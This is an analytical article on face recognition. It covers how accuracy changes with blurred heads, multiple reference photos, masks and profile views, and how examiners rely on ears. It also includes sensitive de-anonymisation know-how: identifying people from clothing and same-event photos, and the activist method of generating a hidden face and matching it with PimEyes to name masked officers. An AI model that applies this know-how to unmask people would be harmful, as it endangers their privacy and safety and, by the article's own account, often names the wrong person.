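For blurred heads and ten photos, the correct validation accuracy is 86.7% within events and 28.8% across events. Confusing visible with blurred heads inflated the result by about five points. Leaving out "within events" is far more misleading, because accuracy on blurred heads is only about a third as high when the photos come from different occasions.

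Press coverage also made this study and the work of McPherson and colleagues from the same year seem more alike than they were. Quartz's *None of your pixelated or blurred information will stay safe* described their method as 18% more accurate "in a comparable test". The tests were not very comparable, because McPherson and colleagues trained their celebrity network on about 115 photos per person and showed it only cropped faces. Their co-author Vitaly Shmatikov acknowledges in the Quartz article that the Max Planck study is more nuanced because it uses contextual clues.

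### Clothes matter more than the black box

In the final test, when the reference photos came from the same event, covering the head with a black box lowered the first step's accuracy by about 15 points, from 86.4% to 71.1%. Leaving the head visible but using reference photos from other events lowered it by about 41 points, to 45.8%, even though a shorter list of names (199 instead of 581) made that test easier.

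Part of the within-events score comes from near-duplicate photos. In 2017, Oh and colleagues measured this with a deliberately crude method. They shrank each head to 40 by 40 pixels, blurred it, and gave each probe the name of the person in the reference photo with the most similar pixel values. This method can only recognise almost identical pictures, yet it was right 33.8% of the time within events and 6.8% across events.

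The follow-up also tested each source of information separately, on the same people as the final test of 2016 and with visible heads.

| What the system used | Within events | Across events |
|---|---|---|
| Full-body rectangle | 69.6% | 20.4% |
| Head | 76.4% | 36.5% |
| Specialised face recogniser | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| All 17 lists of numbers | 86.8% | 46.5% |
| All 17 lists and the face recogniser | 90.4% | 70.6% |

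The full-body rectangle, which is mostly clothing, loses more than two thirds of its accuracy when the occasion changes. The face recogniser loses about a tenth, even though it gives no result for the roughly 17% of heads on which it can't find the facial features. Clothes can make up for a hidden face within an event, but the face is the most reliable evidence across events, so obscuring it there reduces accuracy much more.

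The result was similar for people who had turned away or covered their faces. When the detector found no face in a probe, the follow-up's strongest system was right about 80% of the time within events and about 20% across events. The first step had scored 19.6% across events when the researchers blacked out every probe.

The setting contributes less than the clothes. In validation, the whole-picture network alone identified 27.1% of people within events, compared with about 1% for guessing. Adding it to the networks for the other four regions raised accuracy only from 91.14% to 91.16%, perhaps because the body rectangle already contains some of the background.

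Clothing remains a problem for *person re-identification*, the task of recognising a person's whole body across cameras. Researchers now test systems separately on people in the same clothes and in changed clothes, as *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) does. With changed clothes, the system in *QA-ReID* (2026) ranks the right person first in 64.1% of searches on a collection of 221 people and in 42.9% on another of 152 people. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 90.2% on a third collection, VC-Clothes, but the pictures in that collection come from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V.

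Such systems depend little on the face. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that blurring faces reduced accuracy only slightly, similar to the drop of about one point that Dietlmeier and colleagues measured. On the benchmark's surveillance images, a whole-body network did better than a face recogniser, and combining the two made the results slightly worse.

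Near-duplicates can still inflate results. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) describes the usual test of whether people remain recognisable after software alters their appearance in a video. In that test, the search can match a frame to the altered version of the same moment, with the same pose, viewpoint and background.

Hiding only the face is therefore weak protection for someone who wants to stay anonymous if clear photos from the same day are online. *ReGenHuman* (2026) says clothing, tattoos and background can reveal a person whose face is perfectly hidden, and *MIRAGE* (2026) adds posture and gait. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026), of the human rights groups WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, pass on experts' advice to cover faces, bodies and identifying surroundings with solid blocks of colour. When people need anonymity,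 Human Rights Watch has since 2024 filmed them from behind objects, facing away or only as shadows.

In a two-page summary of their study, Oh and colleagues advise users to avoid having tagged photos of themselves from the same event, and say this protects them better than blacking out every head. The final test supports this advice. The complete system recognised 51.1% of people when their heads were visible but the tagged photos came from other events, and 71.3% when every head was blacked out but the tagged photos came from the same event.

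### Why the researchers call their results a lower bound

Although accuracy falls so much across events, Oh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the privacy lost by posting photos. Their system used only the pictures. A real searcher could also use a photo's time and place, the camera that took it, comments from friends, and posts by the same person on other networks. Companies also had millions of training photos that the researchers lacked.

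The follow-up supports this argument for visible heads, because adding an existing face recogniser raised accuracy across events from 46.5% to 70.6%. A face recogniser can't help with a blacked-out head, but better links between photos could. In validation, the complete system named 39.2% of single blacked-out probes across events. It would have named 53.8% with perfect knowledge of which photos in an album show the same person. The networks of 2016 may also have failed to use information left in blurred images, because Mahloujifar and colleagues later showed that common blurring software can be partly reversed.

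The lower bound applies to a searcher with the same advantages as the researchers, such as a social network that holds the albums and the tags. A police force searching for a stranger has a much harder task than the study's system, which chose among at most 581 names that always included the right one, in photos where a person had already marked every head.

Oh and colleagues removed some of these advantages in 2017. A face detector found the heads, including those of bystanders who were not enrolled, and the system could label a person as unknown. The test used visible heads and the 17 lists of numbers, without the face recogniser. With the threshold set so that the system wrongly named an average of one stranger per photo, the share of enrolled people it named correctly fell from 87.7% to 76.3% within events and from 46.7% to 25.3% across events.

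## How much does each additional reference photo help?

Extra reference photos help, but each usually adds less than the one before, and none can supply detail missing from the probe. On clear airport photos, the best algorithm in a NIST simulation missed 0.13% of travellers when it had one reference photo per person and 0.02% when it had about six. On surveillance video, going from one clear reference photo to seven has added about 1 to 13 percentage points to rank-1 accuracy, depending on the system. The gain also depends on how the system combines the photos, and is larger when they differ from one another.

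### Ways to combine several photos

The simplest method stores every reference photo separately, compares the probe with each one, and keeps each person's highest score. A single photo in the right pose can therefore be enough for a match. For example, if a probe shows Ana in half profile and her four reference photos score 0.45, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.12, her score is 0.45, whereas averaging would give 0.22.

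Another method averages a person's embeddings and compares the probe with the result. Averaging reduces the effect of a smile or shadow that appears in only one photo and keeps what the photos have in common. For example, if a different probe of Ana scores 0.35, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.31 against her photos, but 0.37, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 against Ben's, a system that uses only the highest score would identify the probe as Ben, even though Ana's average is higher, at 0.33 to 0.24.

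*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* hypothesizes that when the person in the probe photo is not enrolled, the top match may result from a chance likeness in expression, beard or lighting that the matched person's other photos don't share. This could explain errors like the one with Ben. The study also cites earlier work in which using several photos per person reduced false matches and made systems less sensitive to pose and ageing.

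In a plain average, bad images can outweigh good ones. Kim, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster and Aggregate*, worked on surveillance videos with up to 500,000 frames, most of them poor. Giving good frames more weight is not always enough. If one good frame has a weight of 10 and a hundred bad frames have a weight of 1 each, the bad frames still make up 91% of the total weight. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a network to sort the frames into a fixed number of groups by traits such as brightness, pose and quality, and then set each group's weight.

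*TransFIRA+* (2026) uses a network to predict whether each image's embedding lies closer to the centre of that person's embeddings than to anyone else's centre. The system drops the images that don't meet this condition and combines the embeddings of the rest, giving more weight to those predicted to lie closer to their own centre. If it drops every image, it produces no combined embedding. Weighting of this kind matters most for video frames and mixed collections of reference photos, because a handful of good portraits would all get similar weights.

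### Two different photos can be worth more than ten similar ones

The value of variety follows from the geometry of averaging. For embeddings of length 1, a probe's score against the average of k photos is

S = s / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

Here s is the probe's mean score against the individual photos, and c is the mean similarity between two different photos of the person. The square root is the length of the averaged embedding, which the cosine formula divides by. Embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter.

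The table applies the formula to a probe that scores 0.40 against every single photo. These are calculated values, not test results.

| Similarity between the reference photos | 1 photo | 2 photos | 4 photos | 10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (nearly identical) | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.422 | 0.434 | 0.442 |
| 0.50 (very different) | 0.400 | 0.462 | 0.506 | 0.539 |

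Ten nearly identical reference photos help barely more than one, and two very different photos help more than ten that have a similarity of 0.80 to each other. Combining varied photos raises the right person's score, while a stranger whose scores against the individual photos average zero still scores zero, so the gain separates the right person from most other people.

The calculation assumes that every photo matches the probe equally well, which is often untrue. If Ana's front view scores 0.40, her profile scores 0.15, and the similarity between the two photos is 0.50, the average scores 0.32, worse than the front view alone. Keeping the best score avoids that loss. Photos that differ in age, pose and lighting help mainly because one of them is more likely to resemble the probe. In the photo-album study of 2016, an extreme case, photos from the same occasion as the probe helped far more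 than photos from other occasions.

The formula also shows why extra reference photos can't make up for a poor probe image. If blur has reduced the mean score to 0.10, ten very different photos raise it only to 0.13.

### More photos also give strangers more chances

When a system keeps the best score from several photos of each person, each added photo also gives a stranger another chance to match. Comparing the probe with k photos of each of N people takes kN comparisons. At the one-in-a-million error rate used earlier, going from one photo per person to six would raise the risk of a false match among 10,000 people from about 1% to 5.8%. The real increase should be smaller, because photos of the same person resemble one another and their errors are not independent.

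The thresholds in NIST's airport simulation show the effect. To hold false positives at 1 in 3,333 searches, Grother and colleagues had to set the threshold for VisionLabs-10, the most accurate algorithm, at 0.818 with one photo per person and 0.868 with about six. The older NEC-3 needed 0.659 and 0.671. (Each developer uses its own scale, so only the change within an algorithm means anything.)

Grother and colleagues say their analysis does not settle whether extra photos raise the false positive rate, because they reset the threshold each time. But most algorithms, with the exception of Idemia-7, needed a higher threshold to keep the rate constant, which suggests that the rate would have risen at a fixed threshold. They also leave open whether a traveller with dozens of stored photos would attract an unusual number of false matches, as do the people biometrics researchers call "lambs".

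In the experiments of Pangelinan and colleagues, the best threshold also rose when the number of photos went from one to four, from 0.455 to 0.519 for clear probes and from 0.352 to 0.382 for blurred ones. They defined the best threshold as the value at which misses and false positives were equally common, so the increase reflects higher scores for both enrolled people and strangers. Adding photos to a gallery therefore requires setting the threshold again.

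### One photo or six at the airport

Grother and colleagues simulated 567 departing flights with 420 travellers each. The reference photos came from the travellers' earlier arrivals in the United States, and the probes from departures. Many of the pictures fell short of passport quality because the head was slightly turned or lit strongly from behind, but the travellers cooperated in having them taken. Each gallery held people from a single region of the world, which makes false matches more likely.

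The test ran every flight with one reference photo per traveller and again with an average of about six. The table shows results for five of the 29 algorithms.

| Algorithm and date | Travellers missed, one photo | Travellers missed, about six photos | Flights without a miss, one photo | Flights without a miss, about six photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10, February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 428 | 545 |
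| Trueface-0, January 2021 | 0.66% | 0.08% | 154 | 476 |
| SenseTime-5, December 2020 | 0.45% | 0.28% | 233 | 319 |
| Microsoft-6, October 2018 | 0.71% | 0.23% | 155 | 361 |
| NEC-3, October 2018 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 66 | 111 |

With six photos, VisionLabs-10 and Trueface-0 made between a sixth and an eighth as many errors, while NEC-3 improved by only about a quarter. NEC-3's age does not fully explain its smaller gain. Microsoft-6 dates from the same month and cut its misses by two thirds, while the much newer SenseTime-5 cut them by little more than a third.

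Grother and colleagues suspect that their procedure limited how much NEC-3 improved with extra photos. They enrolled each photo separately, as working systems usually do, so the algorithm could not select or merge photos when it built the gallery. But they tested the other algorithms the same way, and most improved much more. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the number of photos. With one photo per traveller, VisionLabs-10 missed far fewer people than NEC-3 did with six.

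Even the best result is far worse than six independent attempts would give. If each photo failed independently 0.13% of the time, all six would fail in about one boarding in 200 million billion (0.0013⁶). The actual failure rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Part of the difference may come from travellers who had only one photo, since six is an average. If 15% of travellers had a single photo and the system missed 0.13% of them but nobody else, the overall miss rate would be 0.02%. The NIST report does not give that share, so these travellers could account for all of the remaining misses or very few.

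The probe is the other likely cause. If a traveller looks down or stands against a bright window, that flaw may keep the picture from matching any of the six reference photos. The regional results contain a hint of this. For flights to North Africa with several photos per traveller, 13 of the 20 algorithms charted had exactly the same miss rate, 0.54%, far above the best algorithms' overall rate. All 13 probably failed on the same few searches because of bad probes or perhaps a photo filed under the wrong name, and more reference photos would not fix either problem.

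The simulation can't show how much each additional photo helped, because Grother and colleagues tested no number of photos between one and six. If the remaining 0.02% of failures all came from probe images too poor to match any reference photo, the second photo would have supplied nearly all the gain, because two independent chances to match each traveller would cut the other 0.11% of failures to about one in 800,000.

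### One to four photos with a blurred probe

Pangelinan and colleagues tested the steps in between with degraded probes. Their gallery held police-style portraits of 12,926 men. For 2,123 of them, the most recent portrait served as the probe and older ones as reference photos. Although each man's photos were taken on different dates, all had a frontal pose, a neutral expression and even lighting.

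The table shows how often the top score for an enrolled man passed the threshold. In the first four rows, the researchers chose the best threshold for each combination of probe quality and number of photos. In the last two rows, they kept the threshold at 0.495, which suits clear probes.

| Probe and threshold | 1 photo | 2 photos | 3 photos | 4 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, best threshold | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
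| Blurred, best threshold | 87.5% | 91.1% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels, best threshold | 86.6% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| Shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, best threshold | 63.2% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Blurred, fixed threshold | 22.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% | 45.3% |
| Shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, fixed threshold | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

With the best threshold, the second photo added 3.6 percentage points for blurred probes, and the third and fourth added about one point each. The share of blurred probes of people who were not enrolled that the system wrongly accepted also fell, from 12.2% with one photo to 6.8% with four. Using four photos instead of one removed almost half of both kinds of error.

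The gain looks much larger with the fixed threshold, where using four photos instead of one doubled the share of blurred probes that passed, from 22.6% to 45.3%. Most blurred probes score too low for a threshold designed for clear faces, so each extra photo gives them another chance to pass. However, the photos often match the same probes. If the four attempts were independent, 64% of probes would pass.

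Probe quality mattered far more than the number of photos. With one reference photo, probes of 18 by 18 pixels passed the threshold 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for probes of 14 by 14 pixels. Adding three more photos raised the rate for the smaller probes by only 3.5 percentage points. A probe that passed could still be matched to the wrong man. Among the smallest probes that passed, the top candidate was the right man in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the gallery.

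These experiments test the number of reference photos better than their variety, because all the photos are similar portraits. Photos with more varied poses and lighting might help more. The blur is also artificial, and the test includes only men whom MORPH, the source collection, labels as Black.

### One photo or seven with surveillance video

*An Automatic System for Unconstrained Video-Based Face Recognition* (2018) describes IJB-S, a benchmark built from real surveillance video, with 202 people and 398 videos. In one test, the gallery holds a single high-resolution photo of each person. Another test uses the same video probes but a gallery of seven photos per person, taken from the front and the side.

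Early results showed little benefit from additional photos. According to *Boosting Unconstrained Face Recognition with Auxiliary Unlabeled Data* (2020), a version of ArcFace had a rank-1 accuracy of 50.39% with one photo and 52.25% with seven. In 2022, Kim and colleagues reported 69.26% and 70.32% for a stronger network with plain averaging.

*PETALface* (2024), which adapts a recognition network to low-resolution faces, reports larger gains. All figures in this table come from that paper.

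| Network | Rank-1 accuracy, one photo | Rank-1 accuracy, seven photos | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, not adapted | 32.01% | 43.82% | 11.8 |
| Swin-B, not adapted | 33.23% | 46.22% | 13.0 |
| PETALface, 4 million training photos | 37.12% | 43.63% | 6.5 |
| PETALface, 12 million training photos | 44.40% | 51.09% | 6.7 |

Additional photos helped the unadapted networks most. With one photo, the unadapted Swin-B was clearly behind the adapted version trained on the same 4 million photos, but with seven it did slightly better. Accuracy was lower than Kim and colleagues reported, even though their study is older, so the two groups probably processed the videos differently. Comparisons between one and seven photos are therefore safer within a single study than across studies.

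The benefit of additional photos is less certain when the system has to reject strangers. Kim and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of enrolled people correctly identified was 57.06% with one photo and 56.89% with seven. In *ARoFace* (2024), which trains networks to tolerate badly aligned faces, the share fell from 47.87% with one photo to 46.34% with seven. With the version of ArcFace tested in 2020, it rose from 32.39% to 34.87%. These results are probably mixed because additional photos also raise some strangers' scores, so the threshold has to rise.

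Newer networks are more accurate with one photo than PETALface was with seven. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, puts the best rank-1 accuracy on the one-photo test at about 73%. *SapiensID* (2025), which presents a single network for faces and whole bodies, reports 75.8%. Even allowing for differences in video processing, a gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain without better networks and training. NIST's simulation gave a similar result with much clearer photos.

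### When photos are plentiful but poor, or the probe is very poor

A few good reference images work better than many bad ones. IJB-S also has a test in which both the probes and the reference images come from surveillance video. *ARoFace* lists results for the same ArcFace network with both kinds of reference. Its rank-1 accuracy was 70.31% with seven clear photos per person and 32.13% with surveillance video, which supplies far more images of each person, most of them poor. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of people correctly identified fell from 56.89% with the clear photos to 5.32% with the video.

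Newer methods have narrowed this gap only a little. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes a network with several specialised parts that each learn to handle different regions of the face. The network scored 44.81% when both the reference images and the images to be identified came from surveillance video, versus 38.32% for PETALface. With false positives held at 1%, it identified 14.85% of people.

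Clear reference photos can't make up for a very poor probe either. *SapiensID* tests its network by matching drone video with several clear photos per person. The network scored 31.6%, less than half the 75.8% it scored when matching ordinary surveillance video with a single photo. Using the whole body from the drone video instead of just the face raised the score to 39.2% with the same reference photos.

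Narayan and Patel also tested their network on BRIAR, a collection of footage showing people from long distances and from the air. The gallery held 86,958 clear photos of 615 people, or about 141 each. Even with that many photos, and after training on other footage from the same collection, the network ranked the right person first in only 73.1% of searches.

The analysis of the network suggests why adding many photos helps so little. A network relies on fine features, such as skin texture and the details around the eyes and mouth, when a photo is clear, but has to use the broad shape of the face when the photo is badly degraded. Another sharp portrait mostly adds fine detail that the network cannot find in the probe.

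## How much does covering part of the face reduce accuracy?

The best systems tested in 2020 missed 2.4% to 5% of people when the face in the photo being checked was masked, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% when it wasn't. Many systems that did well on uncovered faces missed 10% to 40% of masked ones. These figures come from NIST tests that compared one pair of photos at a time, which is easier than searching a gallery. Error rates for sunglasses, caps and side views are harder to find. Software that draws the hidden part of a face produces a plausible face, but adds no information about whose it is.

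### What a covering does to each step

A covering can make a search fail before any matching takes place. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, counted how often each algorithm produced no embedding from a masked photo, either because it found no face or because it rejected the one it found. Many algorithms rarely failed this way, but the failure rate for some was as high as 100%. An algorithm may also detect something else as a face and produce an embedding of that, which leads to a low score that looks like any other.

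Even if the detector finds the face, errors in estimating the hidden alignment points can shift the crop. The network then processes the whole crop, including the covering, so the embedding combines features of the face and the covering.

We can illustrate the effect of this mixing with a simplified model in which the embedding of a masked photo is √0.7 f + √0.3 m, where f is the direction the face would have without a mask and m is a direction shared by everyone in that kind of mask. We assume that f and m are at right angles, that two unmasked photos of the same person score 0.70, and that strangers score 0 on average.

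| Photos with a mask | Score, same person | Score, two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0 |
| One | 0.59 | 0 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.30 |

If only one of the two photos being compared shows a mask, the right person's similarity score falls, so the system misses more people. If both photos show masks, everyone's score rises because the masks resemble each other. Real masks also hide facial detail, which lowers the right person's score further.

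In NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) found that many algorithms missed fewer people when both photos had masks than when only the probe did. But at the same threshold, most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many pairs of strangers. If a system normally accepts one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through 1,000 people has about a 1% risk of a false match. If both photos had masks, the risk would be between 10% and 63%. Adding a masked photo to the gallery can therefore do more harm than good unless the system raises its threshold for masked pairs.

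### NIST's tests with drawn masks

For the first study, published in July 2020, Ngan and her co-authors used software to draw masks on photos of travellers entering the United States. They compared these with clear portraits from applications for immigration benefits. The two sets held 6.2 million photos of a million people. All 89 algorithms dated from before the pandemic, and their developers had not expected a test with masks.

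The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it accepted no more than one in 100,000 pairs of strangers as a match. The most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people whose masks reached almost to the eyes and covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of unmasked people missed 20% to 50% of masked ones.

Accuracy on clear faces was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. Slides by Ngan (2020) give two examples of older algorithms tested with a wide, light-blue mask at the usual height. The mask raised the share of people missed from 0.4% to 2.4% for one algorithm and from 1% to 43% for the other.

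The November study added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020. The table shows how many times more people the median algorithm missed with a mask than without one. The last row compares two mask shapes.

| Mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms submitted since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Over the nose, usual height | about 25 times | about 20 times |
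| Almost up to the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |
| Wide mask compared with a rounder one | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |

Even a mask that left the whole nose visible made the older algorithms miss ten times as many matches. Lost information is probably not the only reason, since the eyes and brows were visible too. The newer algorithms improved most on this mask and least on the one that reached almost to the eyes. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained their networks to cope with masks, since training cannot recover the features that a mask hides.

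Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones, and Ngan and colleagues do not know why.

The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower among the newer algorithms than among the older ones, and a few developers cut their miss rates by as much as a factor of ten. The best results with masks were about as good as the best results without masks in mid-2017, so the leading developers' accuracy on masked faces was roughly three years behind their accuracy on unmasked faces. Some algorithms from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate.

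At a checkpoint, a traveller who fails face recognition can normally try again with a better pose or in better light. Ngan and colleagues warn that trying again may not help if the traveller is wearing a mask, because the mask still covers part of the face.

These miss rates would be higher in a search, because a large gallery needs a stricter threshold. NIST's researchers expected their one-to-one results to give only a first indication of how masks affect searches.

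### How training moves the weight to the eyes and brow

A developer can train a network to handle masks by drawing them on some of the training photos and keeping each photo's name label. The mouth and chin are hidden in those photos, so the network can reduce its errors on them only by using the eyes, brows and bridge of the nose better. Training also pushes the vectors for masked and unmasked photos of the same person towards the same direction, which teaches the network to ignore the mask. In the calculation above, this would shrink the share of m.

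NIST tests algorithms without seeing how they work inside, so it did not know which developers trained this way. The results suggest that at least two developers, Idemia and Pensees, solved the problem of masks appearing in both photos, because their algorithms had nearly the same false match rate whether neither photo, one photo or both had a mask.

Ngan and colleagues sketch another design that would have this effect. The system computes two embeddings from every unmasked photo, one of the full face and one of the area around the eyes. When it detects a mask, it computes only the eye-area embedding. It compares full-face embeddings if both photos are unmasked and eye-area embeddings otherwise, so the mask is never part of the comparison.

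### What drawn masks leave out

NIST drew the masks onto existing photos, so they fit every face, while a real mass-produced mask may gape or slip. The drawn masks were also a single flat colour, although many people wore patterns or logos, which might confuse the step that locates the face. Nor could they affect the camera's exposure. With a real mask, automatic exposure may brighten the picture to compensate for black fabric and wash out the eyes, or darken it for white fabric. The travellers were also cooperating and mostly looking at the lens, unlike most people filmed by a security camera.

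Tests with real masks confirm that the camera matters. The 2020 Biometric Technology Rally was a US government test in which volunteers walked past commercial systems. One camera failed to capture 6% of unmasked faces and 14% of masked ones, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. In another 1% of cases with masks, the software could not find the face in the picture. The 96% in the headline is the best result. A test that starts from photos already taken would not count the failed captures.

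NIST continued its masked-face test after 2020. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, by the software company Neurotechnology, lists 263 submitted algorithms in total and places the company's own third for masked probes. The 2020 reports remain the better source for error rates, because a rank does not show how many people a system misses.

A newer experiment, reported in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025), tested 61 forensic examiners, 39 professional teams and six algorithms on 20 pairs of photos, each with one masked and one uncovered face. Examiners and teams did better than untrained people, teams made the fewest errors of the human groups, and the algorithms were highly accurate. But 20 pairs are too few to distinguish a good algorithm from an excellent one, because an algorithm that got all 20 right could still have a true error rate of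 up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Sunglasses, caps and side views

The NIST mask studies give no error rates for sunglasses or caps. Some of the travellers wore ordinary glasses, but the researchers had no record of which travellers did, and they didn't draw glasses onto the photos themselves.

Sunglasses probably reduce accuracy more than their size suggests, because they cover the region that a network trained on masked faces relies on most. *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features* cites earlier experiments in which people made more recognition errors when the eyes were covered than when the mouth was. This is only indirect evidence about networks, which may use different features than people do. A mask and sunglasses together leave little more than the forehead, hair and ears visible, and a cap can hide much of that too.

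A face in profile hides one eye and one corner of the mouth, so the system has to estimate some of the alignment points here too. NIST's one-to-one test has a separate category for photos of heads turned 45 degrees or more. An algorithm's rank in this category can differ from its rank on frontal photos. In March 2026, a new algorithm from the US company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on police portraits but came 14th on turned heads, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Singal (2026) lists matching profile photos among the things developers now compete on as the gaps in overall accuracy narrow (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*).

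When the head is turned, a suitable reference photo can solve much of the problem. If the gallery includes a profile of the same side, both pictures show the same features. A clear reference photo can't do this for a mask, because it shows a mouth and chin that the probe lacks.

### What examiners can do with one feature

Photos of covered faces often go to a human examiner. In a NIST experiment published in October 2026, *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues measured how little of a face trained people need to see to identify someone. They recruited 27 specialists from US federal agencies. In each of 24 trials, a specialist saw fully visible photos of two similar-looking people and a completely covered photo of one of them, and had to decide which person the covered photo showed.

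The specialist could uncover nine features, such as the ears, nose or forehead, of the hidden face one at a time. Fourteen specialists chose which features to uncover. The other thirteen followed a fixed order. In half the trials, this order began with the feature that differed most between the two visible people, and in the other half it began with the most similar one. A separate group of 34 non-specialists had rated the similarities beforehand.

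| Order of features | Decided after one feature | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the specialist | 76% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Most different first | 55% | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| Most similar first | 35% | 37% | 16% | 8% |

When specialists chose which feature to look at and decided after seeing only one, they were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the ears far more often than any other feature, and the ears accounted for 74% of these correct decisions. Across both groups, decisions based on the ears alone were right 93% of the time. The figure for the forehead was 94%, but specialists chose it so rarely that the true figure could be as low as 71%.

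The preference for ears matches what practitioners report. In a survey that accompanies *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, 63 practitioners (52.5%) mentioned ears when asked how they compare faces, and only two mentioned the forehead.

The scoring rules partly explain why the specialists decided so quickly. A right answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 200, a difference of 300. The first feature carried no penalty, but each further one lost 30 points. Uncovering a second feature therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who is already 95% sure. In casework, a mistake matters much more than the time a second look takes, and Hahn and colleagues do not propose replacing the full comparison of every visible feature that professional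 guidelines require.

Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST's facial recognition research*, reported in November that examiners can often identify someone from one or two features. In the experiment, examiners chose between two people, one of whom was always the right answer. A feature that distinguishes two people may not be enough to pick one person out of 10,000. The researchers also dropped pairs of faces in which at least half of the raters could not see one of the features, so hair or a hat rarely got in the way. The experiment had no comparison group of untrained people, so it can't show how much of the accuracy comes from training. Hahn (2026), in *Facial Recognition Experts Can Identify You by … Your Ears?*, presented the work to a general audience on NIST's site.

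Even so, the results suggest that face recognition software may be discarding useful evidence when the face is covered. A surgical mask leaves most of the ear visible, but many systems crop the image to a tight square around the eyes, nose and mouth, which leaves out most of the ears. Hahn and colleagues propose training algorithms using specialists' knowledge of which features best identify a person.

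### Can AI reconstruct the face behind a mask?

In 2025, activists said they were using AI to identify masked officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Dominick Skinner, who runs the ICE List project from the Netherlands, told Ng that the group could "reveal a face using AI" if at least 35% of it was visible (*AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*). He estimated that he and his volunteers had publicly named at least 20 officers filmed wearing masks during arrests.

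The group uses an AI model to estimate, from a video screenshot, what the officer looks like without a mask. Volunteers then run the generated face through search engines such as PimEyes, which looks for similar faces in photos across the web and often leads to a LinkedIn or Instagram profile. Other volunteers check the match before the group publishes a name.

Skinner says about 60% of the results are wrong matches. The other 40% may not all be right, because some searches may find nobody. Skinner would not name the AI model, ICE did not comment on whether the published names were correct, and PimEyes did not respond to questions. Ng does not mention any independent check of the 20 names or any test on masked people whose identities were already known. Without such a test, which would be easy to run with volunteers, the method's accuracy is unknown.

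Some correct matches are still plausible. The largest mask in NIST's tests left only about 30% of the face visible, less than Skinner's 35%, yet the best algorithms matched about 95% of people in one-to-one comparisons. They did this without generating a lower face. The eyes and brow can therefore be enough, given a good image and a system trained for masks. A frame from a shaky arrest video is usually a much worse image than a border photo.

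The generated mouth and chin can't add evidence of who the person is, because the program had no image of the real ones. It creates them based on its training photos, and people with similar eyes and brows can have quite different jaws. The detail added to restored blurred faces is invented in the same way.

A generated face may still help a search engine. Software that was never trained on masks may fail to find a masked face, or may match it to other people in masks, and a generated chin avoids both problems. But the software also uses that chin to compute the embedding, as if it were real. If the chin happens to look like Ben's, it raises Ben's score even when the officer is somebody else. Comparing only the area around the eyes, as in the design that NIST's researchers sketched, avoids the mask without inventing anything.

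PimEyes searches millions of images, which makes false matches even more likely. Even at NIST's strict setting of one false match per 100,000 pairs, a search through a million strangers would return about ten false matches. The check by volunteers therefore matters more than the generated picture. It has to use other evidence, because comparing the profile photo with the generated face only confirms that the search engine found someone who looks like an invented person.

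Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Ng that face recognition becomes "rather unreliable" when it scans an artificial image instead of a face. Before the ICE List, US police departments had also searched with edited photos and artists' sketches.

In court, federal lawyers challenged state laws that require immigration officers to show their faces, citing a face recognition project presented as able to identify officers. *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* (Park, 2026) reports, based on reporting by Wired, that the project was a work of art about surveillance and could not identify anyone.

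## What happens when the person is not in the gallery?

When someone has no reference photo, the system should report no match, but many systems name somebody else instead. Requiring a minimum similarity score prevents most of these false matches, but it also rejects many enrolled people when their faces are blurred or tiny. In a crowd with few enrolled people, most alerts can be false even if the system wrongly matches only one stranger in a thousand.

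The system can correctly name only people who are enrolled. If a share e of the people in the probes are enrolled, and the system recognises a share r of those, it correctly names e × r of everyone. If 30% are enrolled and the system recognises 80% of them, it correctly names 24% of everyone, and even perfect recognition would raise this only to 30%. Adding photos of people who are already enrolled can raise r but not e.

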